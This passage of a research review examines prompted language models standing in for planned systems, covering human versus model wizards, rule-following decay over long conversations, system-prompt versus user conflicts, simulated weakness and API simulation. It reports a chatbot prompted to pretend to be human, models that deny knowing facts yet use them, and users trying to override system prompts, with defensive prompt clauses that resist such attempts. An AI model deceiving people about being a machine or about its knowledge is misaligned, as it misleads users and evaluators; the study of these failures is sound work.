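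The experts noticed the pushiness and the false assumptions mainly in the conversations with people, so the first stage had given little warning of them. Leslie may have been too agreeable. Leslie's messages had an average sentiment of 0.71, compared with 0.26 for the human participants, and Jamie's pushiness would be hard to spot if Leslie didn't object to it. The simulated conversations thus exaggerated Jamie's repetition and largely hid two faults that mattered more to the people Jamie talked to.

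A designer would need to treat these faults differently. Swapping roles was a failure of fidelity because it broke an explicit instruction. Being pushy didn't break any, since Jamie's instructions were to persuade the other person to adopt an electric car and didn't cover what to do if they refused. Fang and colleagues took the pushiness as a sign that GPT-4 lacked good persuasion strategies. They may be right, but they hadn't asked it to use any. One more sentence in the prompt might have fixed the problem, and a finished chatbot with the same gap in its specification might be just as pushy.

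Having a person approve each message can also reveal such gaps. In the SocraBot sessions, Gmeiner and colleagues had the human wizard write a short explanation every time they withheld one of the model's messages. This gave the team a record of where and why the prompt was failing, and the user never saw the rejected messages. However, a person has to sit through every session, and avoiding that was much of the reason for using a model as the wizard.

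### Do good ratings show that the chatbot is feasible?

Fang and colleagues argue that the positive reactions of both the people and the simulated participants support "the feasibility and potential of the envisioned technology". The simulated reactions are very weak evidence for this. Leslie, a simulated participant, was GPT-4 with a prompt that told it to engage with the conversation, so its positive reactions are more informative about GPT-4 than about chatbots for electric cars.

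The human ratings are better evidence, but the study had no ratings of a human wizard or a finished chatbot to compare them with, so nobody knows whether 4.40 is high for a friendly 12-turn chat. People might have given a human wizard 4.7, or they might have given any polite partner 4.4. The review *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* asks what level of performance designers should aspire to when they prototype with a language model, and they can't answer that from a rating without a baseline.

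The ratings also don't measure whether the chatbot does its job, which is to change people's minds about electric cars. The researchers report that the tone of Jamie's messages had no effect on the persuasion outcome, but they don't report how many people Jamie persuaded.

A further problem is that Jamie's prompt said to pretend to be human, although the study was meant to predict reactions to a machine. This reverses the ordinary Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person pretends to be a machine. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which telling people that they were talking to a bot affected how well it persuaded them. Many of their own participants guessed that Jamie was a bot because it typed faster than any human could, although they found its messages natural. The average ratings therefore mix people who thought they were talking to a bot with people who didn't, and the first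 group is the better guide to a chatbot that admits to being one. The survey asked participants whether they thought Jamie was a bot, so the researchers could have reported the two groups separately.

How much this matters depends on what the company plans to build. If that is GPT-4 with a very similar prompt, the ratings show that people can enjoy talking to the product. If it is a smaller specialised model that the company would train, the ratings show only that a chatbot this pleasant can exist, not that the company can make one.

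The researchers reasonably answer some of this by saying that the wizard is there to draw out people's reactions to an imagined technology "rather than becoming the envisioned technology itself", and to help designers explore what it could be. They add that simulation should never replace tests with real people before release. For this purpose, the study worked well. It showed that a persuasive chatbot will meet people who can't afford the car, and that it shouldn't assume they can charge one at home. These are facts about drivers, so they would hold whichever model the company used. But the same answer undercuts the argument for feasibility, because if Jamie isn't the planned chatbot, Jamie's popularity can't show that the planned chatbot will work.

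### Language models against human wizards

Several other studies, all with robots, included the human wizard that this one lacked. In *Wizard-of-Oz vs. GPT-4* (Vrins, Pruss and colleagues, 2024), 27 people brainstormed twice with a Furhat robot, which was controlled once by a human wizard and once by a language model. A Bayesian analysis found "substantial" evidence that people thought the robot equally socially intelligent in both cases. By the usual convention, that means the data were three to ten times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People slightly preferred the model and could reliably tell which was which.

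*Social Robots as Creative Partners* (2026) also comes from Tilburg University and has the same robot, task, design and number of participants, so it may well describe the same sessions. It adds that people found the robot equally creative whether a language model or a person controlled it, but that those who considered themselves creative gave it higher ratings only when the model did. So different people may be giving the high scores even when the averages match, and a designer who used the model to find out which customers would like a robot could get a different answer from one who used a person.

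*A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, found a clear gap between a human operator and GPT-4o. A mobile robot gave visitors to an aquarium in Osaka a five-minute tour of three kinds of pufferfish. A human operator spoke for the robot in 212 sessions and GPT-4o in 65. An operator drove the robot in both cases, and software made the human voice sound like the robot's, which removes one of the problems with the ERICA recordings.

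Visitors rated the human-operated robot 6.0 out of 7 on average and the GPT-4o version 5.4. The difference was significant for nine of the eleven questions, all except how actively visitors took part and how much their interest in the fish had grown. The widest gap, 6.1 against 5.3, was for whether the robot's speech suited the situation. GPT-4o spoke for about twice as long at a time (8.8 seconds against 4.5), expressed less empathy and used more of its turns to prompt visitors to ask or guess something (16 per cent against 7).

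The comparison wasn't entirely fair, but most of the unfairness probably helped GPT-4o. Its speech recognition needed quiet, so the researchers ran its sessions only when there was little background noise, and visitors may well enjoy a tour more when it is easier to hear. An operator could also step in when GPT-4o said something false. But the human operators could watch live video, while GPT-4o had only a transcript and a one-sentence description of what the visitor was looking at, so part of the gap may come from what each could see. *Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026) reports a similar pattern with another robot. Human operators did better at tasks that required awareness of the surroundings, while people preferred a language model with no visual input for tasks that needed quick access to broad information.

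The same group had earlier tried to make human and AI operators indistinguishable. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) told 34 people that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to guess whether a human or an AI was operating a robot. For half the participants, a human typed the robot's lines. For the other half, the operator was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Each person interacted with the robot four times, asking about a university building or handing over a package, and guessed after each interaction. They were right 52 per cent of the time.

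The model didn't usually seem human. People guessed "AI" in 53 of its 68 interactions, but they also did so in 50 of the 68 with a human operator. The results also cast doubt on the researchers' view that people recognised the model by its made-up answers. People identified the model correctly in six of the eight interactions in which it invented something, or 75 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of its interactions overall.

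People couldn't tell the operators apart, but when they asked for information, they had 10 to 12 exchanges with the human operator and fewer than six with the model. The cause was probably an artificial delay. The researchers made the model wait one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or roughly 19 seconds for 60 characters, to avoid the kind of superhuman typing speed that gave Jamie away. Dividing the length of these sessions by the number of exchanges gives about 40 seconds per exchange with the model and 22 with the human. The delay was supposed to imitate a human typist but seems to have been far too long. Even a perfect imitation would have been wrong for predicting how people would use a finished robot, which wouldn't need to type slowly. A designer should give the stand-in the delay that the target system will have.

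These studies all compare a language model with a person. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a language-model wizard with the system later built to replace it, like Thomason and Litman's comparison of a human wizard with their physics tutor. For Jamie, this would mean building the specialised chatbot, recruiting another group of drivers without electric cars, and giving them the same 12 turns and survey.

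## Whether a prompted model keeps to its specification

Jamie's swap of roles was a single slip by a 2023 model. Other researchers have since measured how often much newer models break their instructions. A designer can use these results to estimate how closely a stand-in is likely to follow its specification.

### How researchers count broken rules

A program can check some rules. IFEval, a test set from 2023, has about 500 prompts with requirements such as writing more than 400 words, and a program that counts words gives the same result every time. But many rules in a real specification concern tone or content. No simple program can determine whether a car assistant sounded too sure of itself, so researchers ask a second language model, known as a judge, whether the answer complies.

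Judge models also make errors. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on answers that other models had deliberately written to keep or break a rule. The judge they chose caught 98.8 per cent of the violations but also failed 11.5 per cent of the answers that kept the rule, so a perfect model would appear to comply only about 88 per cent of the time.

Judges can also be too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten rules per prompt, in which a judge passed 66 per cent of the answers and a program passed 21 per cent. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when a user's request contradicts the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes before any user arrives, judges tend to prefer the answer that obeys the user. Most of them did worse than random guessing on such cases. This bias is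 a particular problem for stand-ins because their specification normally goes in the system prompt.

Testing a system prompt over many turns means generating a lot of text if every test question needs its own long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, reduced this by reusing conversations. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, cut each one off at different points, and asked the same test questions after every cut. Any change in the answers then comes from the conversation before the cut.

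### Compliance falls as the rules multiply

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules never changed, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every essay against its rules. For each model and number of rules, the table gives the percentage of 160 essays that broke no rule.

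| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| Calculation: each rule kept 98% of the time | 82 | 67 | 45 | 20 |

The last row shows the expected results for a model that keeps each rule 98 per cent of the time, whether or not it keeps the others. The three commercial models do better than this with 10 rules and far worse with 40. If Sonnet's failures were independent, its results would mean that it kept each rule 99.4 per cent of the time in a list of 10 but only 96.5 per cent in a list of 40. The added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones, so the longer lists didn't contain harder rules on average.

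Part of the explanation is that rules interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) measured how hard it is to follow two instructions together and found that the average conflict between pairs grows with the number of instructions. Its example is a prompt that caps an answer's word count, its sentence count and the length of each sentence, where any two of the limits are easier to meet than all three.

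The number of rules also matters by itself. Kutomanov's own experiment avoids conflicts by using unrelated rules, each of which replaces a particular word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could apply about 37 such rules before its accuracy fell below 95 per cent, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

Eliav found no general way to increase compliance by moving the rules. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7 points.

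### Twenty rules over ten turns

Suppose a specification has 20 rules, and the model keeps each one with probability 0.98 on any turn, whatever happens to the other rules and on the other turns. Then:

P(all rules kept in one turn) = 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

P(all rules kept for ten turns) = 0.98^200 ≈ 0.02

So a model that seems very reliable would violate its specification in a third of its turns and in almost every ten-turn conversation. The single-turn figure is realistic, since it falls between those for Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet in Eliav's test.

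The ten-turn figure is less realistic, because failures tend to come in clusters. A hard question can make a model break several rules at once. Once a car assistant has guessed about the traffic, its guess stays in the transcript, and it may well keep guessing. If the average stays at 98 per cent, clustering leaves more conversations without any failure, because the same number of failures falls in fewer conversations.

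In an extreme example, the model always keeps 19 of the rules but breaks the twentieth on every turn in 40 per cent of conversations. On average, it still keeps 98 per cent of the rules and makes four errors per ten-turn conversation, but 60 per cent of conversations are now flawless, up from 2 per cent. However, in a study with ten participants, about four would meet a stand-in that broke the same rule on every turn, so they would be rating a different system from the one the designer specified.

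If a model follows each of 20 rules in 98 per cent of turns, the share of flawless turns can be as low as 60 per cent, if no two failures coincide, or as high as 98 per cent, if they always do. Conflicting rules lower the share, because when keeping one rule means breaking another, the two failures never coincide and so spoil more turns. Applying the single-turn share to a ten-turn conversation also assumes that the tenth turn is as good as the first, and it usually isn't.

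### Compliance falls as the conversation lengthens

Studies in 2024 had already found that models keep to their instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. In MMMT-IF, a test that Kutomanov describes, models met 81 per cent of their requirements on the first turn and 64 per cent on the twentieth. Some other early studies of instruction drift had two models talk to each other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the partner. Jamie's repetitiveness shows how large the partner's effect can be.

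Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models in conversations of 50 turns, using rules taken from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky". They fixed the user's questions in advance, so every model faced the same ones. Between the first and last turns, average accuracy fell by 26 per cent with one rule and by 38 per cent with three rules from the start. It fell by 63 per cent when the three rules arrived one at a time, partly because the models had only one rule to follow at the start and three by the end. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12 per cent with one rule, 25 per cent with three at once and 40 per cent with three in sequence.

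When a new rule replaced the old one, even late in the conversation, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. So the models could still follow an instruction on turn 41 if they had just received it. This decline is a problem for an ordinary stand-in, whose specification appears only once, at the start.

Drift may also level off. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) cites work in which models settled at a stable distance from their goal. In the paper's own test, compliance under pressure stopped falling after the second turn. These results don't necessarily contradict the steady decline in *SEQUOR*, because the tests apply different kinds of pressure and measure drift differently. The paper also found that models could correctly restate constraints they were breaking, so asking the stand-in whether it remembers its rules tells a designer little about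 whether it follows them.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Over the conversation the characters faded, and the answers grew more like those of the same model with no character at all. This happened faster when the user wanted help with tasks than when the user interviewed the character. A stand-in's users have tasks, so it will tend to revert to its supplier's ordinary assistant at the faster rate. Few product tests will last as long as these conversations, though, which ran for 100 rounds and were longer than 99.99 per cent of the chats in a large public collection.

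### When a user asks for something the specification forbids

Users of a real product will sometimes ask for what its specification rules out, and safety testers will do so on purpose. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts between system prompt and user. In some, the system prompt bans a word and the user asks the model to say it. Others are less direct, such as a request for "a couple of examples" when the banned word is "example".

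The models followed the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of cases on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3 per cent and Qwen 3 at 60.4. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6 per cent, so most of the failures come from conflict between the two. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8 per cent of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2 per cent of the time. When the system prompt required certain details in the answer and the user wanted them left out, the models included them 68.7 per cent of the time. That last figure is probably a concern for a car maker whose specification requires a safety warning.

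*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found even less agreement among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another. McCauley and colleagues also had the user ask only once, so their figures don't show what happens when the user keeps insisting.

### Instructions to be worse

Many planned systems will be less capable than the model standing in for them, so their specifications require the model to act as if it doesn't know something or to make mistakes. This is hard for human wizards, as the kitchen study showed, and for models. Most of the evidence comes from education, where researchers want simulated students to test tutoring software.

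An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, gave three models algebra questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. The prompts described five students, from a near-expert to one who had mastered very little. All three models answered at least 96.8 per cent of the questions correctly whichever student they were playing. Setting a skill level from 1 to 5 worked only slightly better, as the model still got 89.7 per cent right at the lowest level tested.

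*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox, and argues that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. But simulated students don't always do better than real ones. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *HACHIMI-II*. On a Brazilian school exam, the real students got 39 per cent of the answers right and the role-playing model got about 82. On questions for Chinese third-graders, the children got 83 per cent right and the model got about 50. In both cases, almost all the simulated students got the same score. A designer who prompts a model to act as a weak system may therefore get one that is much stronger or weaker than intended.

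A program can make a simulated student answer wrongly at the right frequency. An and colleagues used a program to decide in advance, from a profile of what the student knows, whether each answer would be wrong and which step would fail. The language model only wrote an explanation to match. Accuracy then ranged from 44 per cent for the weakest student to 85 per cent for the strongest.

A simulated student can make the right number of errors but on the wrong questions. As a control for their program that simulates students, An and colleagues scattered the same number of errors over random questions. Accuracy was almost identical, and only the location of the errors distinguished the two methods. For a simulated student with gaps in the early material, the error rate on the weak skill was 22 percentage points higher than on the other skills with the program, and 6 points higher with random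 errors. Because no real students took part, this mainly confirms that the program follows its profile.

Jiang and colleagues gave a model a description of a real student, based on the student's earlier answers, and asked it to predict what that student would do next, rather than telling it to be the student. A program then turned the prediction into limits on the answer. In one example, the question asks for the average speed of someone who walks to a town at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. The role-playing models all gave the correct answer, 12. The new method predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the student got the question wrong.

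With this method, the simulated students' average scores came within two percentage points of the real students' scores on all three sets of exam questions. The match on individual questions was much weaker. The simulated and real students were both right or both wrong on 75, 61 and 63 per cent of questions, compared with about 72, 51 and 52 per cent if errors had been scattered at random at the same overall rates. So the method partly predicts which questions a student will fail, but less well than the close match in averages suggests. In tutoring conversations, it reproduced real errors of the same kind, at the same step, 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best role-playing method.

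Simulating ignorance is just as hard for a model, and harder to check. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to play consumers who had never heard of a particular product or organisation. When asked, the simulated consumers never claimed to know it. But they rated real things with a good reputation, such as the fibre supplement psyllium husk, 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names. They rated household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points lower than invented counterparts. Part of the difference could have another cause, because the invented names may not be perfectly matched and real people might also react to how a name sounds. Still, both differences are in the direction one would expect if the models were using facts they had denied knowing.

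Even when a model makes the mistakes a novice would, it may not sound like one. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing learners were wordier, more coherent and more focused on the solution than real learners. A weak system that explains its mistakes this fluently could easily seem more trustworthy than it is.

### A model that found the apps too easy

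The same problem appears when the model plays the user. In a cognitive walkthrough, someone works through tasks in an interface and thinks aloud, so designers can see where newcomers get stuck. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared ten people with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a language-learning app and a travel app.

| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
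| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Points of confusion per session | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Together, the people found ten places where a user might get stuck, while 16 runs with the models found three. A designer who relied on the models would have thought the apps much easier to learn than they are.

People who weren't sure where to go often tried everything, while the models picked the most likely option. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature. The models couldn't make that mistake, because the researchers gave them every earlier screen and decision. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 had wandered almost at random, so the researchers told it to list the possible actions and rate each one before choosing. This stopped the wandering but may also have made the model too rational, which could explain part of the difference from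 people.

In a second study, Zhong and colleagues asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they worked through a task. When GPT-4 flagged a screen, the odds that a person had found it confusing were five to eight times as high as for other screens. For Gemini, they were two to five times as high. The ratings were much less useful when the models saw screens in isolation instead of working through the whole task. As with Jiang's students, the model was better at predicting people's difficulties than at reproducing them.

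### Too able or too forgetful

A stand-in that is too capable makes the planned system look better than it will be. If a car assistant is meant to understand 50 fixed commands but the stand-in understands everything, test drivers never have to rephrase a request. The designer sees no need for a help screen, and the drivers trust the stand-in more than they would trust the finished product.

When a prompted model stops following a rule, the specification usually looks worse. For example, a stand-in told never to guess at road conditions might start guessing on the eighth turn. If the company will enforce the rule in ordinary code, the test makes the product look less safe and less predictable than it will be. A lapse can also make the specification look better, because users may prefer an assistant without an annoying restriction. But if the product will be the same model with the same prompt,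 the test is accurate in this respect, because the product will break the rule in the same way.

The two faults can mask each other in an average rating. A designer can separate them more easily by comparing early and late turns, preferably on the same kind of task, because excess ability is there from the first turn, while forgetting mostly grows as the conversation continues.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

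The easiest remedy is to repeat the rules. In MMMT-IF, putting all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 points. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100 per cent. For a stand-in, this means adding the specification to every turn, hidden from the user.

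Firmer wording helps a model resist users who try to override its rules. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore such attempts, compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. Training also helps, although usually only the model's supplier can do it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions and raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent.

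Software can also check each answer and have the model try again if the answer breaks a rule. In the example with 20 rules, allowing three attempts would raise the share of flawless turns from 67 to 96 per cent, and of flawless ten-turn conversations from 2 to 69 per cent. This again assumes that failures are independent, but a model that breaks a rule because the question is hard may well break it on all three attempts. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of check, but in their tests, most of the improvement came from predicting what the student would do.

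A judge model is a poor choice for checking an answer against many rules. When checking a single rule, the judge in *SEQUOR* rejected 11.5 per cent of good answers. If it made such mistakes independently on 20 rules, it would pass an answer that followed all of them only about 9 per cent of the time. A program should therefore check every rule it can, and a judge should check only the few that need one.

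For planned weaknesses, the best-tested remedy is to take the decision away from the language model, as An and colleagues did. Errors chosen by a program can also recur, as a real system's errors do. They cite BEAGLE, a simulator of student programmers in which a separate program injects flaws. Its errors recurred 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with as little as 7.8 per cent for models that relied on a prompt.

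A simpler option is to tell the model which errors to make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 didn't produce a plausible mix of bugs unaided, but did once its prompt described the common ones and how often they occur. Those bugs had already been collected from real students. A designer can collect such errors for a planned system only if one of its parts, or an earlier version, already exists and has been used long enough to produce them.

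## Language models imitating software services, with and without the code

When a model imitates software that already exists, a tester can send the same request to both and compare the replies. Nobody can do this for Jamie, because the electric-car chatbot it stood in for was never built.

Developers have used models this way since at least 2023. *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality, Refactoring, Requirements Elicitation* (2023) describes an "API Simulator" prompt, which has a model play a software service from its specification so that developers can try the design early. (An API is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs and the replies it returns.)

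A language model can easily produce replies that look right. In *StableToolBench* (2024), three people compared real and simulated replies and couldn't reliably tell them apart. If anything, they found the simulated ones more realistic. So a designer can't judge a stand-in's fidelity by how convincing its replies look.

### A payment service that declines $100.01

Many web applications consist of small programs called microservices, each with one job, such as storing the shopping cart or charging cards. To test an ordering service, developers need something to answer the requests it sends to a payment service. The usual substitutes rely on logs of past traffic. Record-replay returns the stored reply to the most similar past request, while pattern-mining extracts rules and reply templates from the logs.

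Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, put a language model in the service's place, usually Claude Sonnet. The system works like this:

1. A program writes the model's prompt from whatever is available. This can include the source code of the service, the source code of the program that calls it, and a summary of logged traffic.
2. During a test, the model receives each request as it arrives and returns a status code, which reports success or a type of failure, and a reply made up of named fields.
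3. The last 20 requests and replies stay in the prompt, so the model can take into account that, for example, an earlier request reserved the last item in stock.
4. The program clears this history before the next test scenario.

Zhang sent the same requests to the real service and scored the model in two ways. Structural fidelity required every status code to be right and every reply to have the same fields, value types and nesting as the real one. Value fidelity also required the contents visible to the calling program to be ones the real service could have returned. Timestamps and generated identifiers could differ.

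One of the services, part of a demonstration web shop called Sock Shop, declines any charge above $100. When a test charges $100.01, the real service replies with the field "authorised" set to false. Record-replay and pattern-mining approve the charge, because the logs contain no declined payment. The model can find the limit in the service's code and decline the charge. A reply with the right status code and fields but with "authorised" set to true would pass on structure, because true and false are the same type, but fail on values. A developer checking whether the shop cancels an order after a failed payment needs the right value.

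### What the source code adds

Zhang wrote 110 scenarios for 14 services in three applications, concentrating on errors, limits and other cases that logs rarely cover. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each substitute got right.

| | Structure | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Record-replay | 11 | 0 |
| Pattern-mining | 13 | 1 |
| Real recorded replies, adapted to each request | 37 | 7 |
| Model with the caller's code and traffic summary | 33 | 18 |
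| The same, plus one example reply for each type of request | 77 | 40 |
| Model with the service's code only | 97 | 75 |
| Model with the service's code, the caller's code and traffic summary | 99 | 93 |

The comparison with record-replay and pattern-mining is somewhat unfair because the logs for two of the three applications contained no reply contents, so these methods were bound to fail on values. Zhang gave a related method real replies to adapt, and it still reached only 7 per cent. That result is better evidence that recordings don't help much with cases they don't contain.

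The service's code is the most important input. Zhang's claim that the code alone nearly matches the full set of inputs holds only for structure, since the other inputs add about 17 points on values. The remaining errors were small, such as a converted currency amount that was slightly off.

Two of the applications are public, so Claude could have seen their code during training. Zhang wrote the third and never published it, and the model with all the inputs still got 87 per cent of that application's values right, compared with 95 per cent for each of the public ones. Memory therefore can't explain most of the result. However, the services were small, and the experiment capped the code at 8,000 characters, a few pages.

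Without the service's code, the model got the values right in about 20 scenarios, and half of these came from two services. One was a shopping cart whose behaviour the model could infer from the calling program. The model did badly on a service that looked up user accounts, because it had no information about which accounts existed. Its score was lower on the unpublished application (8 per cent) than on the public ones (33 and 15). Zhang attributes the differences to how much of each service's behaviour is visible from outside. The model may also have memorised something about the public services, in which case 18 per cent overstates how well it would do on a system that has never existed.

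Stronger models did not help much. Zhang gave Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 the 90 scenarios that the model had failed without the code, and together they fixed 11. Providing an example reply for each type of request, with the changeable values removed, fixed 56 of the remaining 79. But those 56 were judged on structure only, and about 16 of the 90 had apparently passed on structure already. With the example replies, about 24 more scenarios passed on values than before, still roughly twice as many as the stronger models fixed.

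Examples have helped in other settings too. In *From Word to World* (2025), giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy at predicting the next state of a text-based science environment from 57 to 73 per cent. In a simulated web shop, models' accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s.

Zhang also ran eight end-to-end tests of an ordering service, once with the real services behind it and once with the model imitating those services, given their code. Each test gave the same pass or fail result both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all eight tests used the same ordering service, and a stand-in that produced the right outcome only 69 per cent of the time would still match on all eight about one time in 20.

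### The right reply and the wrong record

Scenarios in Zhang's tests average about 1.7 requests, so the tests will often fail to catch a model that loses track of what it has done. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models correctly track what a system has stored in *EnvSimBench*. They logged 400 transitions from 167 small working programs, such as one for managing investment funds. Each transition consists of the data stored before a request, the request itself, the program's reply and the data stored afterwards.

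The model being tested receives the stored data, the request and the code that handles it. It must produce the reply and a list of changes to the data. Liu and colleagues score these separately:

- Feedback Match requires the reply to be identical to the program's, character for character.
- Config Match requires the stored data to be identical to the program's after the listed changes have been applied.

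In one transition, a user submits a one-time password, and the program updates five fields: whether the check succeeded, when it took place, the number of attempts so far, whether the password has been used, and the state of the session. Six of the seven models gave exactly the right reply, but none got all five fields right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the number of attempts wrong. Its reply gave no sign of the error, but any limit on attempts might later take effect at the wrong time.

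The table gives results for all seven models with reasoning switched off. Each cell shows the percentage of correct replies, then the percentage of correct states.

| | No changes (100 transitions) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 22 | 76.5 / 8.5 | 26 / 4 | 72.5 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 / 100 | 84 / 46 | 65 / 17 | 42 / 24 | 69 / 42.3 |
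| GPT-5.4 | 71 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 17.5 | 74 / 26 | 74.5 / 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 / 100 | 96 / 48 | 68 / 17.5 | 68 / 18 | 74 / 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 99 | 10 / 40 | 12.5 / 12 | 12 / 16 | 25.5 / 37.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 / 99 | 32 / 50 | 22 / 16 | 8 / 22 | 33 / 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77 / 100 | 94 / 44 | 81.5 / 14 | 70 / 28 | 80.5 / 41 |

DeepSeek's results for three to six changes, which Liu and colleagues call medium, show the problem most clearly. It gave the right reply in 153 of the 200 transitions but the right state in only 17, so at least 136 transitions had a right reply and a wrong state.

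The overall state scores look better than they should, because a model that never reported any change would still score 25 per cent by getting every transition in the first column right. DeepSeek's 32.5 per cent is only 7.5 percentage points higher.

### Why the state scores fall

Claude scored low on replies because they had to match the program's exactly. Where the program returned a structured reply with a success flag and a message, Claude often returned only the message. A person would barely notice the difference, though another program might fail on it. Exact matching makes Claude's replies look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain why Claude got the states wrong.

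The state scores have a different problem. A transition counts as wrong if even one field is wrong. Liu and colleagues also generated a larger set of 1,300 transitions, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table compares the seven models' average state score with the score expected if they got each change right 68 per cent of the time, independently of the other changes.

| Number of changes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
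|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average state score (%) | 68 | 35 | 23 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Expected at 68% per change | 68 | 46 | 31 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Most of the fall therefore comes from having to get several things right at once. Liu and colleagues call it a "state-change cliff", a term that describes the drop from four changes to five better than the rest of the fall. The recovery at seven shows that the number of changes isn't all that matters. In the original 400 transitions, the successes with seven or more changes were mostly repetitive operations, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable, or updates that copied values straight from the request.

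Some values were impossible to predict. In the password example, Qwen identified all five fields but gave a time 34 seconds off the one the program recorded. Clock times and other values that exist only once the program runs appear in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes. These values explain only a small part of the low scores, since excluding those transitions would raise DeepSeek's state score for three or more changes from 7.6 to about 10 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 19 to about 25.

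Switching on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, made little difference to most models' state scores. Across the 300 transitions that changed something, DeepSeek's rose from 10 to 19 per cent. The other six models' scores changed by less than 2.5 points and ended between 19.7 and 24.7 per cent. Replies sometimes improved more than states did. Gemini's reply score rose from 72.7 to 86.3 per cent while its state score rose only from 22.7 to 24, so its wrong states became harder to notice.

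Some of the remaining errors should worry a designer. Models often missed side effects. In failed transitions with three or more changes, they left out new records, such as log entries, in 68 to 79 per cent of the cases where the program created them. They also sometimes relied on assumptions about how such a system works instead of the code they were given. When a request added three valid wildlife observations, DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75. A model standing in for an unusual system could likewise behave like a more ordinary one.

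Models with the code got under a quarter of these states right, but a model with the code got 93 per cent of Zhang's scenarios right. Zhang's test was less demanding because it measured only what the calling program could see and allowed timestamps and identifiers to differ. The model also never had to write down what had changed. It could reread the earlier requests and work out the answer when it needed one, and it was correct in all 18 scenarios that tested stored state. So a model that fails to list every change may still answer the next few requests correctly.

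In a long session, though, a stand-in could do worse than the models did in EnvSimBench. Liu and colleagues gave those models the correct stored data every time, but a stand-in has to rely on its own account of what has happened, including any mistakes in it.

### What a specification can replace

An unbuilt system has no code, logged traffic or real replies to use as examples. But Zhang's 18 per cent doesn't predict how well a stand-in would imitate such a system, because many of the failures were about structure, such as the names and arrangement of fields. The designer of a new system decides these and can put them in the specification, along with an example reply for each type of request. The designer could also state the rule for declining the $100.01 charge there in one sentence.

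The 93 per cent isn't a forecast either, because code settles cases that a specification can leave open. If a specification mentions "a limit of $100", it isn't clear whether a charge of exactly $100 should go through. The stand-in will either accept or reject the charge, and the finished service may do the opposite.

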